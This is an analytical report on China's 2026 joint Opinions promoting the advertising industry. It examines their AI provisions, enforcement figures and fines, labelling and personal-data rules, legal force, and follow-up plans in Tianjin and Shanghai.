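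The third case, from June 2026, concerns a bar in Quzhou, in the eastern province of Zhejiang. The bar advertised a uniform party for International Nurses Day with an AI-generated picture of a woman in a cropped nurse's tunic, a miniskirt and black stockings. The text paid tribute to nurses as "angels in white" and promised a cure for loneliness. The market regulator of Kecheng district fined the bar 300,000 yuan, according to China National Radio's *市场监管总局公布7起涉导向违法广告典型案例* (2026).

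The regulator applied the ban in Article 9 of the Advertising Law on advertisements that disturb public order or offend good social morals, which carries a fine of 200,000 to 1 million yuan. The case did not involve deception about a product, and a photograph of a model in the same clothes would have broken the same rule.

The fine was also in line with those for advertisements not reported to involve AI. In May, a regulator in Tianjin fined an online shop 450,000 yuan under the same ban for sexual innuendo in a livestream that sold food. In February, a cemetery in Guangdong paid a fine of 200,000 yuan for promising that a well-chosen grave would make descendants' businesses prosper, and for using the names of national heroes and martyrs. So there is no sign that using AI made the bar's punishment heavier or lighter. AI probably did make the picture cheaper, since a small bar would otherwise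 have needed a model, a costume and a photographer.

### What the count of 15,000 cases includes

From January to May 2026, market regulators across China dealt with 15,000 cases of illegal advertising and collected 69.3 million yuan in fines and forfeited income. National Business Daily's *前5个月全国市场监管系统查处广告违法案件1.5万件* (2026) reproduces a report by the state broadcaster CCTV that gives these totals and describes them as incomplete. SAMR gave the same totals at the press conference.

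SAMR did not say how many of the 15,000 cases involved AI. The total covers every kind of illegal advertising, including posters and leaflets. SAMR may not know the number, because an investigator can prove that a claim in a video is false without finding out whether a person or an AI model made the video.

Most of the penalties were probably small. They averaged about 4,600 yuan per case, and the Quzhou bar paid about 65 times that. The 69.3 million yuan total would cover only about 350 false-advertising fines at the fixed minimum of 200,000 yuan, enough for 2.3% of all cases.

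The fixed fines should normally apply to cheap AI-made fakes. Either regulators caught few of these, or they usually set fines below the normal minimum, which the law allows when there are mitigating circumstances. Many of the 15,000 cases were probably minor breaches by small businesses. The examples SAMR publishes, with fines in the hundreds of thousands, are far from typical.

The count is not much use for judging the campaign either, because only the last five or six weeks of the period fell after 23 April, and many cases regulators closed in those weeks must have begun earlier.

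SAMR reported 20,302 cases and 105 million yuan in penalties for January to June. Subtracting the January to May totals leaves about 5,300 cases and 36 million yuan for June, compared with a monthly average of 3,000 cases and 14 million yuan in the previous five months.

| | Cases | Penalties | Penalty per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to May 2026, monthly average | 3,000 | 13.9 million yuan | 4,600 yuan |
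| June 2026, by subtraction | 5,300 | 35.7 million yuan | 6,700 yuan |

The campaign may explain part of this jump. Local offices may also have closed cases before the half-year deadline, and since the first count was incomplete, some apparent June cases could be late reports from earlier months. The campaigns on small print and on food also produced cases in June.

A comparison with 2025 does not show whether online enforcement had increased. Digital Policy Alert's *General Administration of Market Supervision published enforcement actions against illegal online advertising* (2025) gives 22,185 cases and 111 million yuan for the first nine months of that year, or about 2,500 cases a month. Those cases were all online, whereas the 2026 figures include offline advertising, and it is unclear how many of the 15,000 cases were online.

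SAMR also reported that the share of advertisements its national monitoring centre found to be illegal kept falling in 2025. The AI problem could still have been growing if AI-made fakes were a small part of all illegal advertising and other breaches were declining, or if the monitoring software missed convincing fakes. To test whether the software missed them, SAMR could have people check a random sample of the advertisements it had passed and record which ones were made with AI.

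## What the Opinions promote, June 2026

Sources differ on when the Opinions were issued. On 8 June 2026 Xinhua reported that the six agencies had "recently" issued the document. SAMR presented it at a press conference on 23 June, according to the business news site Yicai. Later accounts, including GALA's, usually give 23 June as the date of issue.

The public could read the full text from 23 June, but the six agencies must have issued it by 8 June, because Xinhua's summary that day covered measures in it, including smarter billboards. The signing date and document number would show the exact day, but China News Service left them and the preamble out of its reprint. The exact date matters little, since no company had to change anything on either day.

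### Six parts and 22 paragraphs

| Part | Paragraphs | Subject | Paragraphs with the words "artificial intelligence" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 4 | Regions, clusters and company size | 4 |
| 2 | 5 to 7 | Technology and innovation | 5 and 6 |
| 3 | 8 to 11 | Brands, consumption, other industries and culture | None |
| 4 | 12 to 14 | Foreign markets | None |
| 5 | 15 to 19 | Regulation, data protection and standards | 16 |
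| 6 | 20 to 22 | Money, training and coordination | None |

The words "artificial intelligence" (人工智能) occur only four times, once in each of those paragraphs. Three mentions are about promoting AI and the fourth is about illegal AI-generated advertising.

This count slightly understates the role of AI. The six agencies also write about compute, "intelligent" outdoor advertising and a better match between advertisements and consumers, which in practice depend largely on AI models. On a generous count, AI has some part in six of the 17 paragraphs that promote the industry (1, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9).

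SAMR's stated reasons for the document also have little to do with AI. According to the state newspaper Economic Information Daily, SAMR saw three problems in the industry: uneven development between regions, too little variety among advertising companies, and too little benefit to the rest of the economy.

The Opinions are better understood as an industrial policy with some AI provisions, most of them in paragraphs 4 to 7, than as an AI policy. Short summaries vary in how much they emphasize AI. Trivium China's *China’s ad industry to get an AI boost* (2026) presents the document as a plan to upgrade advertising with AI, and the official summary that CCTV carried on 23 June singles out AI among the new technologies in part 2. Xinhua's summary two weeks earlier did not contain the words "artificial intelligence".

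### Technology from larger companies

Paragraph 4 is mostly about helping advertising companies of every size grow, from internationally competitive leaders to specialised small firms. At the end of the paragraph, the six agencies encourage platforms, AI research bodies and companies that dominate a supply chain to offer small and medium-sized digital advertising companies open-source technology, compute and shared hardware. This is the only passage in the Opinions on small companies' access to AI.

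A ten-person firm in Zhengzhou, in central China, might make videos for local manufacturers, including the kettle company, and place them on several apps. With an open-source video model, the firm would pay no licence fee and would not have to send pictures of an unreleased product to somebody else's server. But Chinese companies already give many models away, so the part of the paragraph on open-source models adds the least. The firm's bigger problem is that a good video model needs expensive processors, which would stand idle between campaigns. Shared hardware or free hours in a data centre would help much more.

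Companies are unlikely to offer them on a large scale. The six agencies do not specify how much a company should share, at what price or for how long. A platform earns money when advertisements run on its app, so it has good reason to give away tools for making them, but little reason to provide compute to a firm that may spend its clients' budgets on a competitor's app. The most likely result is more free tools that are each tied to one platform, similar to those merchants already have. These could help the Zhengzhou firm, but the kettle company can use them too and may decide that it no longer needs the firm.

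Paragraph 4 also supports applications for the title of "specialised and innovative" company (专精特新), which the government gives to small businesses that are strong in a narrow field. The title can make grants and loans easier to get. A firm that has written its own software for kitchenware videos might qualify, but one that only uses other companies' tools probably would not, because assessors look for research spending.

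### Research and automatic generation

In paragraph 5, the six agencies call for the national science programmes to give more support to advertising technology. These programmes mostly finance universities, research institutes and larger companies, so a ten-person firm could at best join a project as a junior partner. It would benefit later if the research led to software it could afford.

The paragraph also calls for faster adoption of big data, blockchain, the internet of things and AI, in that order. It supports new software and hardware, particularly for making advertisements and measuring their effects.

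Better measurement may help the Zhengzhou firm more than another image generator would. The firm relies heavily on each app's own count of the clicks and sales from the firm's advertisements, and the companies that run the apps benefit from a high count. If a customer sees the kettle on two apps and then buys it, both apps may count the sale. Independent software could correct this double counting if the companies supplied the data.

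The most ambitious idea in paragraph 5 is a combined capacity for data collection, real-time analysis and "intelligent generation" (智能生成). For the kettle company, it could work like this:

1. The system records how people in different places respond to a video.
2. By the evening, it has found that viewers in the north watch for longer when the video opens with steam rising from a cup.
3. It generates ten new openings with steam and shows them to northern viewers the next morning.
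4. It measures the results, drops the weak versions and starts again.

JD.com and ByteDance have already built parts of this loop for their own platforms. The Zhengzhou firm could not build it alone, because the apps hold most of the viewing data. It would have to use a platform's system, supply the starting material and check the output.

Checking the ads could take up much of the time saved. If the system makes ten versions overnight, somebody has to check that none of them gives a boiling time the kettle can't achieve. For a health food, the approval rules would make the loop useless.

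### Data for digital-intelligent advertising

Paragraph 6 supports "digital-intelligent advertising" (数智广告), the six agencies' term for advertising that combines large datasets with AI. The definition is broad enough to cover most of what the large platforms already sell. The newer element is the call to use high-quality datasets on users' behaviour, consumer preferences and contact with media.

For one kettle buyer, the behaviour data might show that she watched the video twice and then searched for kettles. The preference data might show that she usually buys mid-priced appliances, and the media data that she passed a screen advertising the kettle in her office lift. Each record is of limited use alone, but combined they could show, for example, that people who see the lift screen in the morning are more likely to buy from a livestream in the evening, in which case the company should pay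 for both.

The six agencies do not explain who would assemble these datasets, who could use them or what access would cost. The platforms hold most of the data and get much of their targeting advantage from it, so they are unlikely to hand over records of individual users. The Personal Information Protection Law would also make that difficult.

A dataset of summaries seems more realistic. It might show how often buyers of small appliances in each city respond to videos, search results and outdoor screens, without identifying anyone. This would still help the Zhengzhou firm, which can learn mainly from the results of its own clients' campaigns. The National Data Administration signed the Opinions, which makes a shared dataset somewhat more likely than if SAMR had acted alone.

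In the second half of paragraph 6, the six agencies encourage advertising platforms and technical service companies to "make good use" of computing facilities for producing and placing advertisements. These companies would supply the compute, so the Zhengzhou firm would gain only if they passed on lower prices.

If the Zhengzhou firm spent 200,000 yuan a year on rented compute, the Opinions alone would not entitle it to anything back. A company with the same bill could get 60,000 yuan back in a Shanghai district that paid the full 30% under the city's twelve measures.

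### Newspapers and billboards

In paragraph 7, the six agencies say they want traditional media to move their advertising business online faster. They also support outdoor advertising that is digital, intelligent and suited to its surroundings. For instance, a screen at a bus stop could advertise kettles on cold mornings and electric fans on hot afternoons.

The owner of the bus stop would first have to replace a printed panel with a screen, and the paragraph provides for no grant to do that. The Zhengzhou firm would then have to deliver several versions for each site instead of one poster. Generative AI would save the firm money because it could adapt one design for different weather, times of day and neighbourhoods. Under the same paragraph, officials should guide traditional advertising companies into working with technology companies, which might help the firm find a partner to run the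 screens.

The most concrete benefit in paragraph 7 goes to state media. When a news organisation turns its advertising department into a separate company, the new company may qualify for the support already available to cultural institutions that become businesses. A private firm like the one in Zhengzhou cannot use this support.

### A role for each region

Paragraphs 1 to 3 divide the work of the industry between four parts of the country:

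| Region | Intended role |
|---|---|
| East | Research and innovation, international services, and digital advertising clusters worth 100 billion yuan or more |
| Centre | Companies' regional headquarters, data-processing centres and skilled staff |
| West | Digital infrastructure, and multilingual services for Central Asia and South-East Asia |
| North-east | Advertising services for the region's main industries |

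The six agencies also support regional alliances whose members would share information and recognise each other's standards. They want a better system for assessing advertising parks, and digital upgrades for the parks.

The only numerical goal in the Opinions is for 100-billion-yuan (千亿元级) clusters, and it is weak because the six agencies do not define a cluster or say how many the east should have, or by when. If a whole city counts, Shanghai had already passed four times that amount in 2025, by its regulator's figure. The goal would be much more demanding for a single park or district. Shanghai's own goal is more than 480 billion yuan by 2028, according to 上海市市场监督管理局's *上海市推进广告业扩能提质三年行动计划（2026—2028年）* (2026).

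This division may not reduce the regional gap that SAMR complained about. The east gets research and international work, probably the most profitable parts, while the west gets infrastructure, which may employ few people once it is built. But a realistic role may help the west more than being told to copy Shanghai would. For example, a company in Yunnan that already trades with South-East Asia has an advantage in making advertisements for Thai or Vietnamese customers.

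Zhengzhou is in the central group. If a large advertising company opened a regional office there, the ten-person firm might get subcontracts, but it might also lose its best editor to the new office.

### Brands, shoppers and other industries

Part 3 covers how advertising can help the rest of the economy. In paragraph 8, the six agencies want advertising companies to work with manufacturers from product development onwards, so that Chinese products become better-known brands. For the Zhengzhou firm, this could mean advising the kettle company on the design and name of its next model. However, small manufacturers rarely pay for such advice, and paragraph 8 adds no incentive for them to do so.

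Paragraph 9, on consumption, encourages advertising for green, smart and health products, new shops and product launches. It also supports bringing good advertising to counties and villages. The six agencies want advertisements to match their target groups better, which in practice means more AI targeting, although they do not mention it here.

An "Advertising+" (广告+) campaign in paragraph 10 applies the same idea to manufacturing, farming, tourism and services. Its name resembles AI Plus, but it has no adoption targets. The agricultural part is the most specific, with support for regional brands of organic food and products with a protected place name.

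In paragraph 11, the six agencies call for advertising that promotes "socialist culture with Chinese characteristics", better public-service advertisements, and a system for rewarding good creative work. The paragraph does not mention AI or describe the rewards, but they might encourage companies to spend more time on a few good advertisements when AI can cheaply produce hundreds of ordinary ones.

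### Foreign markets

In part 4, the six agencies support advertising companies that expand abroad alongside Chinese manufacturers. They suggest advertising in several languages, adapting advertisements to each country's culture and shopping habits, and using international media platforms. They also plan a list of good advertising agents abroad.

The list could be the most useful item for a small firm. If the kettle company wants to sell in Indonesia, the Zhengzhou firm can translate its video with AI in an afternoon, but it will have trouble judging whether the opening joke works there or which local agent is honest. A reliable list would help it choose an agent. Paragraph 14 also asks for simpler cross-border payments through banks, which matters to firms that buy advertising space in a foreign currency.

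Paragraph 13 also encourages cooperation with international advertising groups and supports festivals, trade fairs and creative competitions in China, to bring ideas and people into the country.

### Money and training

Under paragraph 20, the main paragraph on money, governments at each level are to support eligible advertising companies from their funds for culture, science and similar purposes, within the funds' existing rules and size. The Opinions therefore do not create or enlarge any fund, and money given to advertising companies leaves less for other recipients, such as film studios and theatres.

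This favours companies in places that already have advertising funds. Shanghai was the first Chinese city to set up an advertising fund of more than 100 million yuan, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government, and in March 2026 it announced 41 measures for the industry. In a city without such a fund, a firm like the one in Zhengzhou would have to compete with software companies and museums for general grants.

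The Opinions also tell officials to apply existing tax and fee concessions. SAMR had already collected these in a guide in March 2025. They include relief from the cultural construction fee for small taxpayers and a price advantage for small companies in government tenders. A firm that does not know about them could save money by reading the guide.

Bank lending may be more promising. Paragraph 20 encourages banks to improve loans secured on unpaid invoices or intellectual property, which suits advertising firms because they own few buildings or machines. Suppose the Zhengzhou firm pays an app 300,000 yuan in June for the kettle company's campaign, and the kettle company reimburses the firm in September. A bank that lends 80% of the invoice would give the firm 240,000 yuan in the meantime. At an annual interest rate of 4%, borrowing that amount for three months would cost 2,400 yuan. Banks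 already offer such loans, though, and paragraph 20 does not give them a guarantee or subsidy to lend more.

Paragraph 21 covers training. The six agencies support advertising courses at universities and vocational colleges, training places inside companies and better professional standards. Local governments may publish lists of scarce skills and help people who have them with housing, residence permits and jobs for their spouses. Nothing in the paragraph is specific to AI, but a city could put AI video editors on its list, which would make it easier for the Zhengzhou firm to attract one from elsewhere.

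### How strong the support is

Chinese policy documents use a fairly stable set of verbs, which imply different duties for officials. "Encourage" (鼓励) leaves the decision to a company, bank or local government. "Support" (支持) tells officials to help, but how much they can do depends on their budgets. "Speed up" and "increase" are instructions to officials, but without a date or amount it is hard to show that they have failed to follow them. In the 17 paragraphs that promote the industry, the six agencies use "encourage" ten times and "support" 16 times.

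| Provision | Paragraph | Wording | Amount or deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters in the east | 3 | Support | 100 billion yuan, no date |
| Technology and compute for small firms | 4 | Encourage | None |
| Help from national science programmes | 5 | Increase | None |
| Adoption of AI and other technologies | 5 | Speed up | None |
| Digital-intelligent advertising | 6 | Support | None |
| Use of computing facilities | 6 | Encourage | None |
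| Smarter outdoor advertising | 7 | Support | None |
| Grants from culture and science funds | 20 | Give support | Existing funds only |
| Better loans for advertising companies | 20 | Encourage | None |
| Coordination between departments | 22 | Must | None |

Paragraph 22 contains the clearest orders, and is the only one in which the six agencies use "must" (要) to impose a duty. Government departments must include advertising among the matters they discuss and coordinate, and SAMR must take the lead. This coordination is the firmest commitment in the Opinions. It is of some use because the industry's problems fall between several regulators, but the Zhengzhou firm would not notice the effects for some time.

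The Opinions promise something to "eligible" companies (符合条件的) five times, and each time the benefit comes from a scheme or policy outside the Opinions. Another reason for caution about money is that the six signatories do not include the Ministry of Finance, the central bank or the Ministry of Science and Technology, which oversees the national science programmes. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology did sign and manages some research programmes of its own, so the promise in paragraph 5 may be easier to keep than those that depend on public spending in general.

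The drafters may have left targets out of the Opinions because SAMR was also working on its five-year plan for the industry, where targets usually go, and not because they cared little about the result. The plan appeared in October with a goal of about 10% growth a year, Xinhua reported. But a growth target for the whole industry would not show whether small firms had gained access to compute, or whether anybody had built the datasets in paragraph 6.

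The Opinions could still lead local governments to spend new money. An official in Zhengzhou who wants to subsidise compute for advertising companies can now cite a national document when asking the city's finance bureau for funds, as Shanghai's officials cited AI Plus in 2025. This will be useful in cities that already wanted to help their advertising industries, but cities with little money or interest can repeat the Opinions' wording in their own documents without funding anything.

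## What the Opinions control and what legal force they have, June 2026

Part 5 of the Opinions, paragraphs 15 to 19, covers supervision, data protection and standards. It requires nothing new of companies and mostly tells officials to enforce existing law or prepare new rules. The phrase "must not" (不得) does not appear in the text that China News Service reprinted, and the only mention of penalties, in paragraph 16, is about waiving them.

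| Provision | Paragraph | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Revising the rules on health-product and public-service advertisements | 15 | Announces new rules, without content or date |
| Local legislation on advertising | 15 | Encourages |
| Better monitoring of advertisements | 15 | Instructs regulators |
| Stricter supervision of illegal AI-generated advertising, livestream advertising and citations | 16 | Instructs regulators to enforce existing law |
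| No penalty for minor breaches corrected in time | 16 | Promises to improve an existing system |
| Data classification, export rules and privacy audits | 17 | Restates binding duties |
| Security and privacy certification | 17 | Encourages |
| Technical standards | 18 | Announces standards, most of them probably voluntary |
| Self-regulation by the industry | 19 | Encourages |
| Platforms' responsibility for advertisements | 19 | Restates binding duties |

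### Rules still to be written

The revision that could matter most for AI is to the interim measures on reviewing advertisements for medicines, medical devices, health food and food for special medical purposes. A company that generates 30 versions of a health-food advertisement now needs approval for all 30. The six agencies do not describe the changes they want, but SAMR's 2025 work plan contains some hints. SAMR planned to explore sorting these advertisements into classes for review, and to support a trial of cross-regional reviews for medical devices in the Yangtze River Delta, the area around Shanghai.

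If one approval could cover a fixed script with several backgrounds, a health-food company could make much more use of AI. SAMR could not drop the review altogether, because the Advertising Law requires it. Letting the script vary would also be risky, since changing a few words can turn a registered health function into a promise to cure a disease. SAMR was still working on the revision in November 2026, according to Cover News.

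The other measures due for revision, which cover public-service advertising, date from 2016 and require media companies to carry such advertisements. Paragraph 15 does not connect this revision with AI.

Provinces could create new penalties before SAMR does. The six agencies encourage local legislation, and under the Administrative Penalty Law a provincial people's congress can create fines, within limits. The national rules set no clear fine for sellers who forget to label a truthful AI-made video, and a province could probably use this power to create one. But a video on an app reaches every province, so sellers and platforms would have to follow the strictest province's rules or argue about which province's rules apply.

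The instruction to improve monitoring continues earlier work. Under the 2025 plan, SAMR already aimed to build its own monitoring capacity by the end of that year instead of relying on others.

Paragraph 18 announces standards for advertising technology, companies' internal controls and the measurement of results. The six agencies want a technical body to write these standards. The agencies also encourage companies and associations to write their own, which could become national or industry standards if they work well. Recommended standards like these bind a company only if a contract or a law refers to them.

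The measurement standard could still be useful, since a common definition of which views count would help the Zhengzhou firm compare reports from different apps. Its usefulness depends largely on who writes the definition, because the large platforms have the expertise but also an interest in the result.

In paragraph 19, the six agencies support industry associations that write and update codes of conduct and train companies in the law. A code can cover AI sooner than a regulation, but it binds only companies that accept it, and sellers of fake cures are unlikely to do so.

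### Illegal AI-generated advertising

In paragraph 16, the six agencies tell regulators to step up supervision of three kinds of advertising: advertisements with illegal citations, illegal advertisements in livestream selling, and illegal AI-generated advertising. The word "illegal" (违法) qualifies all three. The instruction therefore covers an advertisement in which a synthetic doctor sells capsules for high blood pressure, which was already illegal, but not a correctly labelled one in which a synthetic presenter describes a kettle accurately.

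SAMR had made all three kinds priorities in its spring campaigns. The Opinions add five other agencies' signatures and call for all six to work together. This could help when one video breaks rules that different agencies enforce. SAMR's local offices can fine a seller for a false claim, while the CAC can look into why the platform failed to notice the missing AI label and recommended the video to so many people. How much the cooperation achieves will depend on how the agencies exchange evidence and decide who acts first, which the Opinions do not explain.

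The Opinions also call for more publicity for serious breaches. An established brand may fear publicity more than the fine. It will do much less to deter a seller whose only asset is a new account, and cheap AI-made fakes may often come from such sellers.

The instruction on citations is easier to apply because SAMR had just finished its guidelines on them. For AI-generated claims that cite no source, regulators still have to rely mainly on the general ban on false advertising.

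### Why the duty to label still applies

The 22 reprinted paragraphs do not mention AI labels. The drafters may have thought a reminder unnecessary because the labelling rules had been in force for nine months and the CAC, which manages them, is one of the six agencies.

Nothing in the Opinions repeals the 2025 labelling measures, so the measures still apply. The measures are themselves a normative document and do not clearly outrank a joint opinion by six agencies. But the Ministry of Public Security, which helped issue the measures, did not sign the Opinions, and it would be odd for the six agencies to abolish the measures without it.

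Two documents with more legal force than the Opinions also require labels. The deep synthesis provisions, a departmental rule, cover realistic synthetic faces, voices and scenes, and the national standard on labels is mandatory. Article 2 of SAMR's 2023 Measures links both to advertising law by requiring internet advertisements to show any information that other laws, departmental rules and mandatory standards require. An advertiser therefore cannot use the Opinions as a defence for leaving out the AI label.

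### No penalty for minor breaches

The six agencies promise to improve the system that exempts companies from penalties for minor advertising breaches they correct in time. Article 33 of the Administrative Penalty Law, which already provides a basis for this system, bars regulators from punishing a breach that is minor, corrected in time and harmless. It also lets them waive the penalty for a first offence if the consequences are slight and the offender corrects it in time. An improved system would probably give clearer examples of minor breaches, so that sellers in different cities get the same treatment.

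A waiver could help small sellers who use AI to write their copy. Suppose a shop asks a language model for 20 product descriptions, and one calls a kettle "the best in China". The Advertising Law bans superlatives like this, and the normal fine starts at 200,000 yuan, which could close the shop. Waiving the fine is sensible if a few hundred people saw the page and the owner deletes the phrase on the day a regulator calls. Such slips will become more common as owners use AI to produce more text than they read carefully.

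The owner also has to correct the cause. If the software generates ten new descriptions every night and "the best in China" reappears the next morning, deleting the first description hardly counts as a correction. The shop would need to change its instructions to the model or add a filter for banned phrases.

A company that uses a synthetic doctor to promise falsely that its product lowers blood pressure is unlikely to get a waiver, because the promise could lead someone to stop taking medicine. The Shanghai regulator's December 2025 guidance similarly calls for strict supervision of advertisements that affect people's health, safety or property, and more tolerance for new kinds of business. A large platform would also find it hard to qualify for a waiver, since a mistake in its software may reach millions of people before anyone corrects it.

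A waiver covers only the regulator's penalty, so buyers could still claim compensation for harm. Sellers may treat the system as permission to publish first and delete later. To prevent this, regulators need to recognise repeat offenders who return under other account names.

### Data classification, exports and audits

Paragraph 17 is in effect the most binding part of the Opinions, because most of it repeats duties that companies already have under other laws. The Data Security Law of 2021 set up the system for classifying data by the harm that a leak or misuse could do, with stricter protection for more sensitive data. For example, a list of buyers' addresses needs much more protection than a list of kettle models.

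The six agencies also want advertising data to cross borders more easily, but under the existing export rules. Since 2024, most companies have been able to send the non-sensitive personal data of fewer than 100,000 people abroad each year without any special procedure. For 100,000 to 1 million people, they need a standard contract or a certificate, and for more than 1 million, the CAC has to assess the transfer. The thresholds for sensitive data are much lower. If the kettle company sends a foreign advertising platform a list of 50,000 Chinese customers so that the platform can find similar people, the company doesn't have to follow these procedures, but it still needs a legal basis for sharing the list, normally the customers' consent.

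Privacy audits are also compulsory. Since May 2025, companies that handle the personal data of more than 10 million people have had to audit their compliance at least every two years. Large advertising platforms handle far more people's data than that. Smaller companies must also audit their compliance but have more freedom over how often. The six agencies encourage but do not require companies to obtain data security and privacy certificates, which could help reassure clients.

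The passage on monitoring companies may have more effect than the rest of the paragraph. These companies check whether advertisements ran and who saw them, so they hold data about people who may never have heard of the companies. The six agencies name them alongside advertising companies and media platforms on lawful data collection and use, and again on privacy audits. Naming them adds no duty, but it could lead regulators to inspect these companies, which have so far attracted less attention than the large apps.

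### Where targeting and privacy conflict

The six agencies want companies to use the rich datasets described in paragraph 6, but they also want personal data protected (paragraph 17). These aims are compatible for many uses of data but conflict mainly when someone wants to link one person's records across several companies.

Of the records about the kettle buyer in the last section, the hardest to justify legally is the one showing that she passed a screen in her office lift. Somebody would have to use her phone's location or recognise her face to know that it was her. The Personal Information Protection Law counts both a record of a person's movements and biometric data as sensitive. The company therefore needs her separate consent and a specific, necessary purpose, and it's doubtful that selling kettles meets the second requirement.

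| Use of data | Can it satisfy both paragraphs? |
|---|---|
| Showing kettles beside videos about tea | Yes, it needs no personal data |
| Comparing how whole cities respond to videos and outdoor screens | Yes, if nobody can identify a person from the figures |
| An app targeting people with its own viewing records | Yes, with a legal basis, clear notice and a working off switch |
| Linking one person's records from several companies | Only with that person's separate consent to the sharing |
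| Using medical records to sell health food | Only with separate consent and a specific, necessary purpose |
| Replacing names with codes and selling the records without consent | No, if someone can still link a code to a person |
| Targeting people by their characteristics after they have refused | No |

Consent would make a linked dataset lawful in many cases, but the dataset would be small. Suppose two apps and the owner of the lift screens have a million customers in common. Each company asks them for permission to share their records, and 30% agree each time. If the three decisions are independent, 27,000 people (2.7%) agree to all three requests. If the same people agree every time, the dataset has 300,000. The real number would probably be in between, and people who agree to all three requests may not shop like the other customers.

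Summaries avoid much of this problem, because properly anonymised information is not personal information under the law. But removing names is not always enough to anonymise it. Suppose a dataset shows that 40 people in an office saw the lift screen and 12 of them bought the kettle. One employee leaves, and the figures for the remaining staff become 39 and 11. Anyone who knows who left can work out that this person bought a kettle. Reporting only on large groups and rounding the figures would greatly reduce the risk, and the results would still be accurate enough for a seller who just wants to know whether lift screens work.

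Paragraph 6 can be carried out lawfully if "high-quality datasets" mostly means good summaries, plus each platform's lawful use of its own records. Such datasets would help with budgeting and design, but much less with finding individual buyers, the task the platforms' prediction models do best.

Removing paragraph 17 from the Opinions would not change this result, because the limit on paragraph 6 comes from the Personal Information Protection Law. Platforms also have a reason to be cautious, because one that contributes nothing to a shared dataset faces no penalty, while one that shares personal data illegally can be fined up to 5% of its yearly turnover in a grave case. The six agencies could encourage lawful sharing by using the standards in paragraph 18 to define a safe summary, for instance by setting a minimum group size, but they have not said they will.

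### What a policy opinion can do

According to CCTV's summary, the Opinions are officially meant to improve coordination between agencies, provide more policy support and give the industry a direction. These aims depend on officials, who have three main ways to make the document affect companies.

The Opinions can affect funding, because local governments can cite them to justify grants. They can also affect enforcement. An office with a few inspectors and thousands of complaints cannot pursue them all, and paragraph 16 gives it a reason to pursue a faked product demonstration rather than a poster with a missing date. SAMR can also influence these choices with enforcement guides. Zuo mentions two recent guides on applying the Advertising Law, which settle disputed questions such as what counts as an advertisement and which office should handle a case. Such guides may affect more cases than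 the Opinions do, because inspectors can apply them directly.

Officials can also write new rules, and the Opinions give some idea of what is coming. A health-food company deciding whether to invest in AI video tools now knows that the review rules are due to change, and it would be unwise to invest on the assumption that they will loosen.

How well the Opinions work depends partly on whether anyone is responsible for each task. Gansu's provincial government named the departments in charge of each task in its 2025 guidance on advertising. In paragraph 22, the six agencies name only the market regulators, as leaders of the whole effort. If nobody builds a safe advertising dataset, SAMR, the CAC and the National Data Administration could each reasonably say it was another agency's job.

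The Opinions cannot excuse a breach of the law. If the capsule company generates a new version of an approved advertisement and runs it without approval, it cannot cite paragraph 5's support for faster adoption of AI as a defence. The Opinions also cannot force a platform to share its compute, or make it liable for an advertisement when the law does not. A regulator that fined a company only for ignoring the Opinions would very likely lose in court, because Chinese courts decide such cases on laws and regulations, and a company can ask the court to review whether a lower-ranking document used against it is lawful.

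### How outside observers read the document

GALA concludes that the Chinese authorities will not be "reflexively suspicious" of AI in advertising and may support new uses of it, but that no existing AI rule has become less strict. The Opinions support both points, since the six agencies promote AI in general and single out only illegal uses for stricter supervision. But regulators ordered to look for illegal AI-generated advertising will probably check AI-made advertisements first, including lawful ones.

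GALA advises taking the most care with AI-generated content and its labels, especially in livestreams and influencer marketing, and with profiling and the use of personal information for targeting. This is good advice, although the labelling requirements come from other rules. GALA is less accurate on finance. It reads the Opinions as promising better access to bank loans for work with foreign partners, but paragraph 14 offers easier cross-border payments, and paragraph 20 encourages lending to the advertising industry in general.

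MLex's *China seeks to boost AI-powered advertising with tighter regulatory guardrails* (2026) describes a balance between wider use of AI and tighter oversight of AI-generated content and personal data. "Tighter" is accurate for enforcement, which the six agencies want to increase. But the word could mislead companies into thinking they face new restrictions, when part 5 contains none that apply yet.

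Trivium China's account emphasizes using AI to generate and target advertisements, and pushing companies to build high-quality data. It describes paragraph 6 fairly, except that "push" is too strong, because the six agencies support the use of such datasets without telling anyone to build them.

The Chinese press paid more attention to growth than to control. Economic Information Daily described a clear path from larger scale to better quality and focused mainly on the regional plan. Xinhua's 8 June summary omitted supervision. CCTV's 23 June summary gave it one of six points but did not mention illegal AI-generated advertising or personal data. A shop owner who read only these summaries would have learned that the government wanted more AI in advertising, but might have missed the enforcement priorities that SAMR presented at its 23 June press conference.

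## What followed the Opinions, July to December 2026

Tianjin, Shanghai and the national government each published a plan for the advertising industry within four months of the release of the Opinions' full text. Shanghai's plan does not name the Opinions, and neither do the official summaries of the other two. But both city plans share wording with the Opinions, so the cities' drafters had very likely read the document or a draft of it.

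Enforcement is harder to link to the Opinions. SAMR's main campaign was already under way in June, and ByteDance's advertising platform cited older rules when it announced that it had closed accounts.

### Tianjin's plan

Tianjin's city government published an action plan for 2026 to 2028 in mid-July, about three weeks after the full text of the Opinions. It wants the city's advertising revenue to grow by at least 15% a year and pass 50 billion yuan by the end of 2028, according to Tianjin Daily's *到2028年底全市广告业务收入力争突破500亿元* (2026). The two targets are consistent if revenue was about 33 billion yuan in 2025, which would be roughly a twelfth of Shanghai's. The government also wants Tianjin to have 40 advertising companies with revenue of at least 100 million yuan each.

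The plan includes a campaign to promote "AI + digital advertising". TMTPost's *天津：加强人工智能生成内容（AIGC）在广告领域研发应用* quotes the passage, which offers city support to companies that rent computing power to train and run specialised models or to label and analyse data. Neither report gives a rate or a cap for this support.

The passage's clause on software and hardware for producing advertisements and measuring their effects is identical to one in paragraph 5 of the Opinions. Three weeks is a short time to write a city plan and get every department to agree, so Tianjin's officials may have worked from a draft of the Opinions.

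At the end of August, Tianjin Daily described how one local company saw the plan. Zhixi Network has served more than 20,000 clients, about 80% of them in Tianjin, and launched its own AI platform for making pictures and videos in 2026. Its chairman, Pan Peng, said the improving policy environment had strengthened the company's resolve. This is weak evidence that the plan changed anything, because the article is friendly publicity and Zhixi had probably started work on the platform before July.

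### Shanghai's plan for 2026 to 2028

The Shanghai regulator issued its three-year plan on 24 August. The plan cites a city document on the service industry and refers to the national government's overall arrangements for advertising without naming any text. Those arrangements presumably include the Opinions.

GMT8 Press' *Shanghai* (2026) reported the city document on 27 May, twelve days before the first news of the Opinions. In it, the city government already called for AI at every stage of advertising, so Shanghai would probably have written a similar plan without the Opinions.

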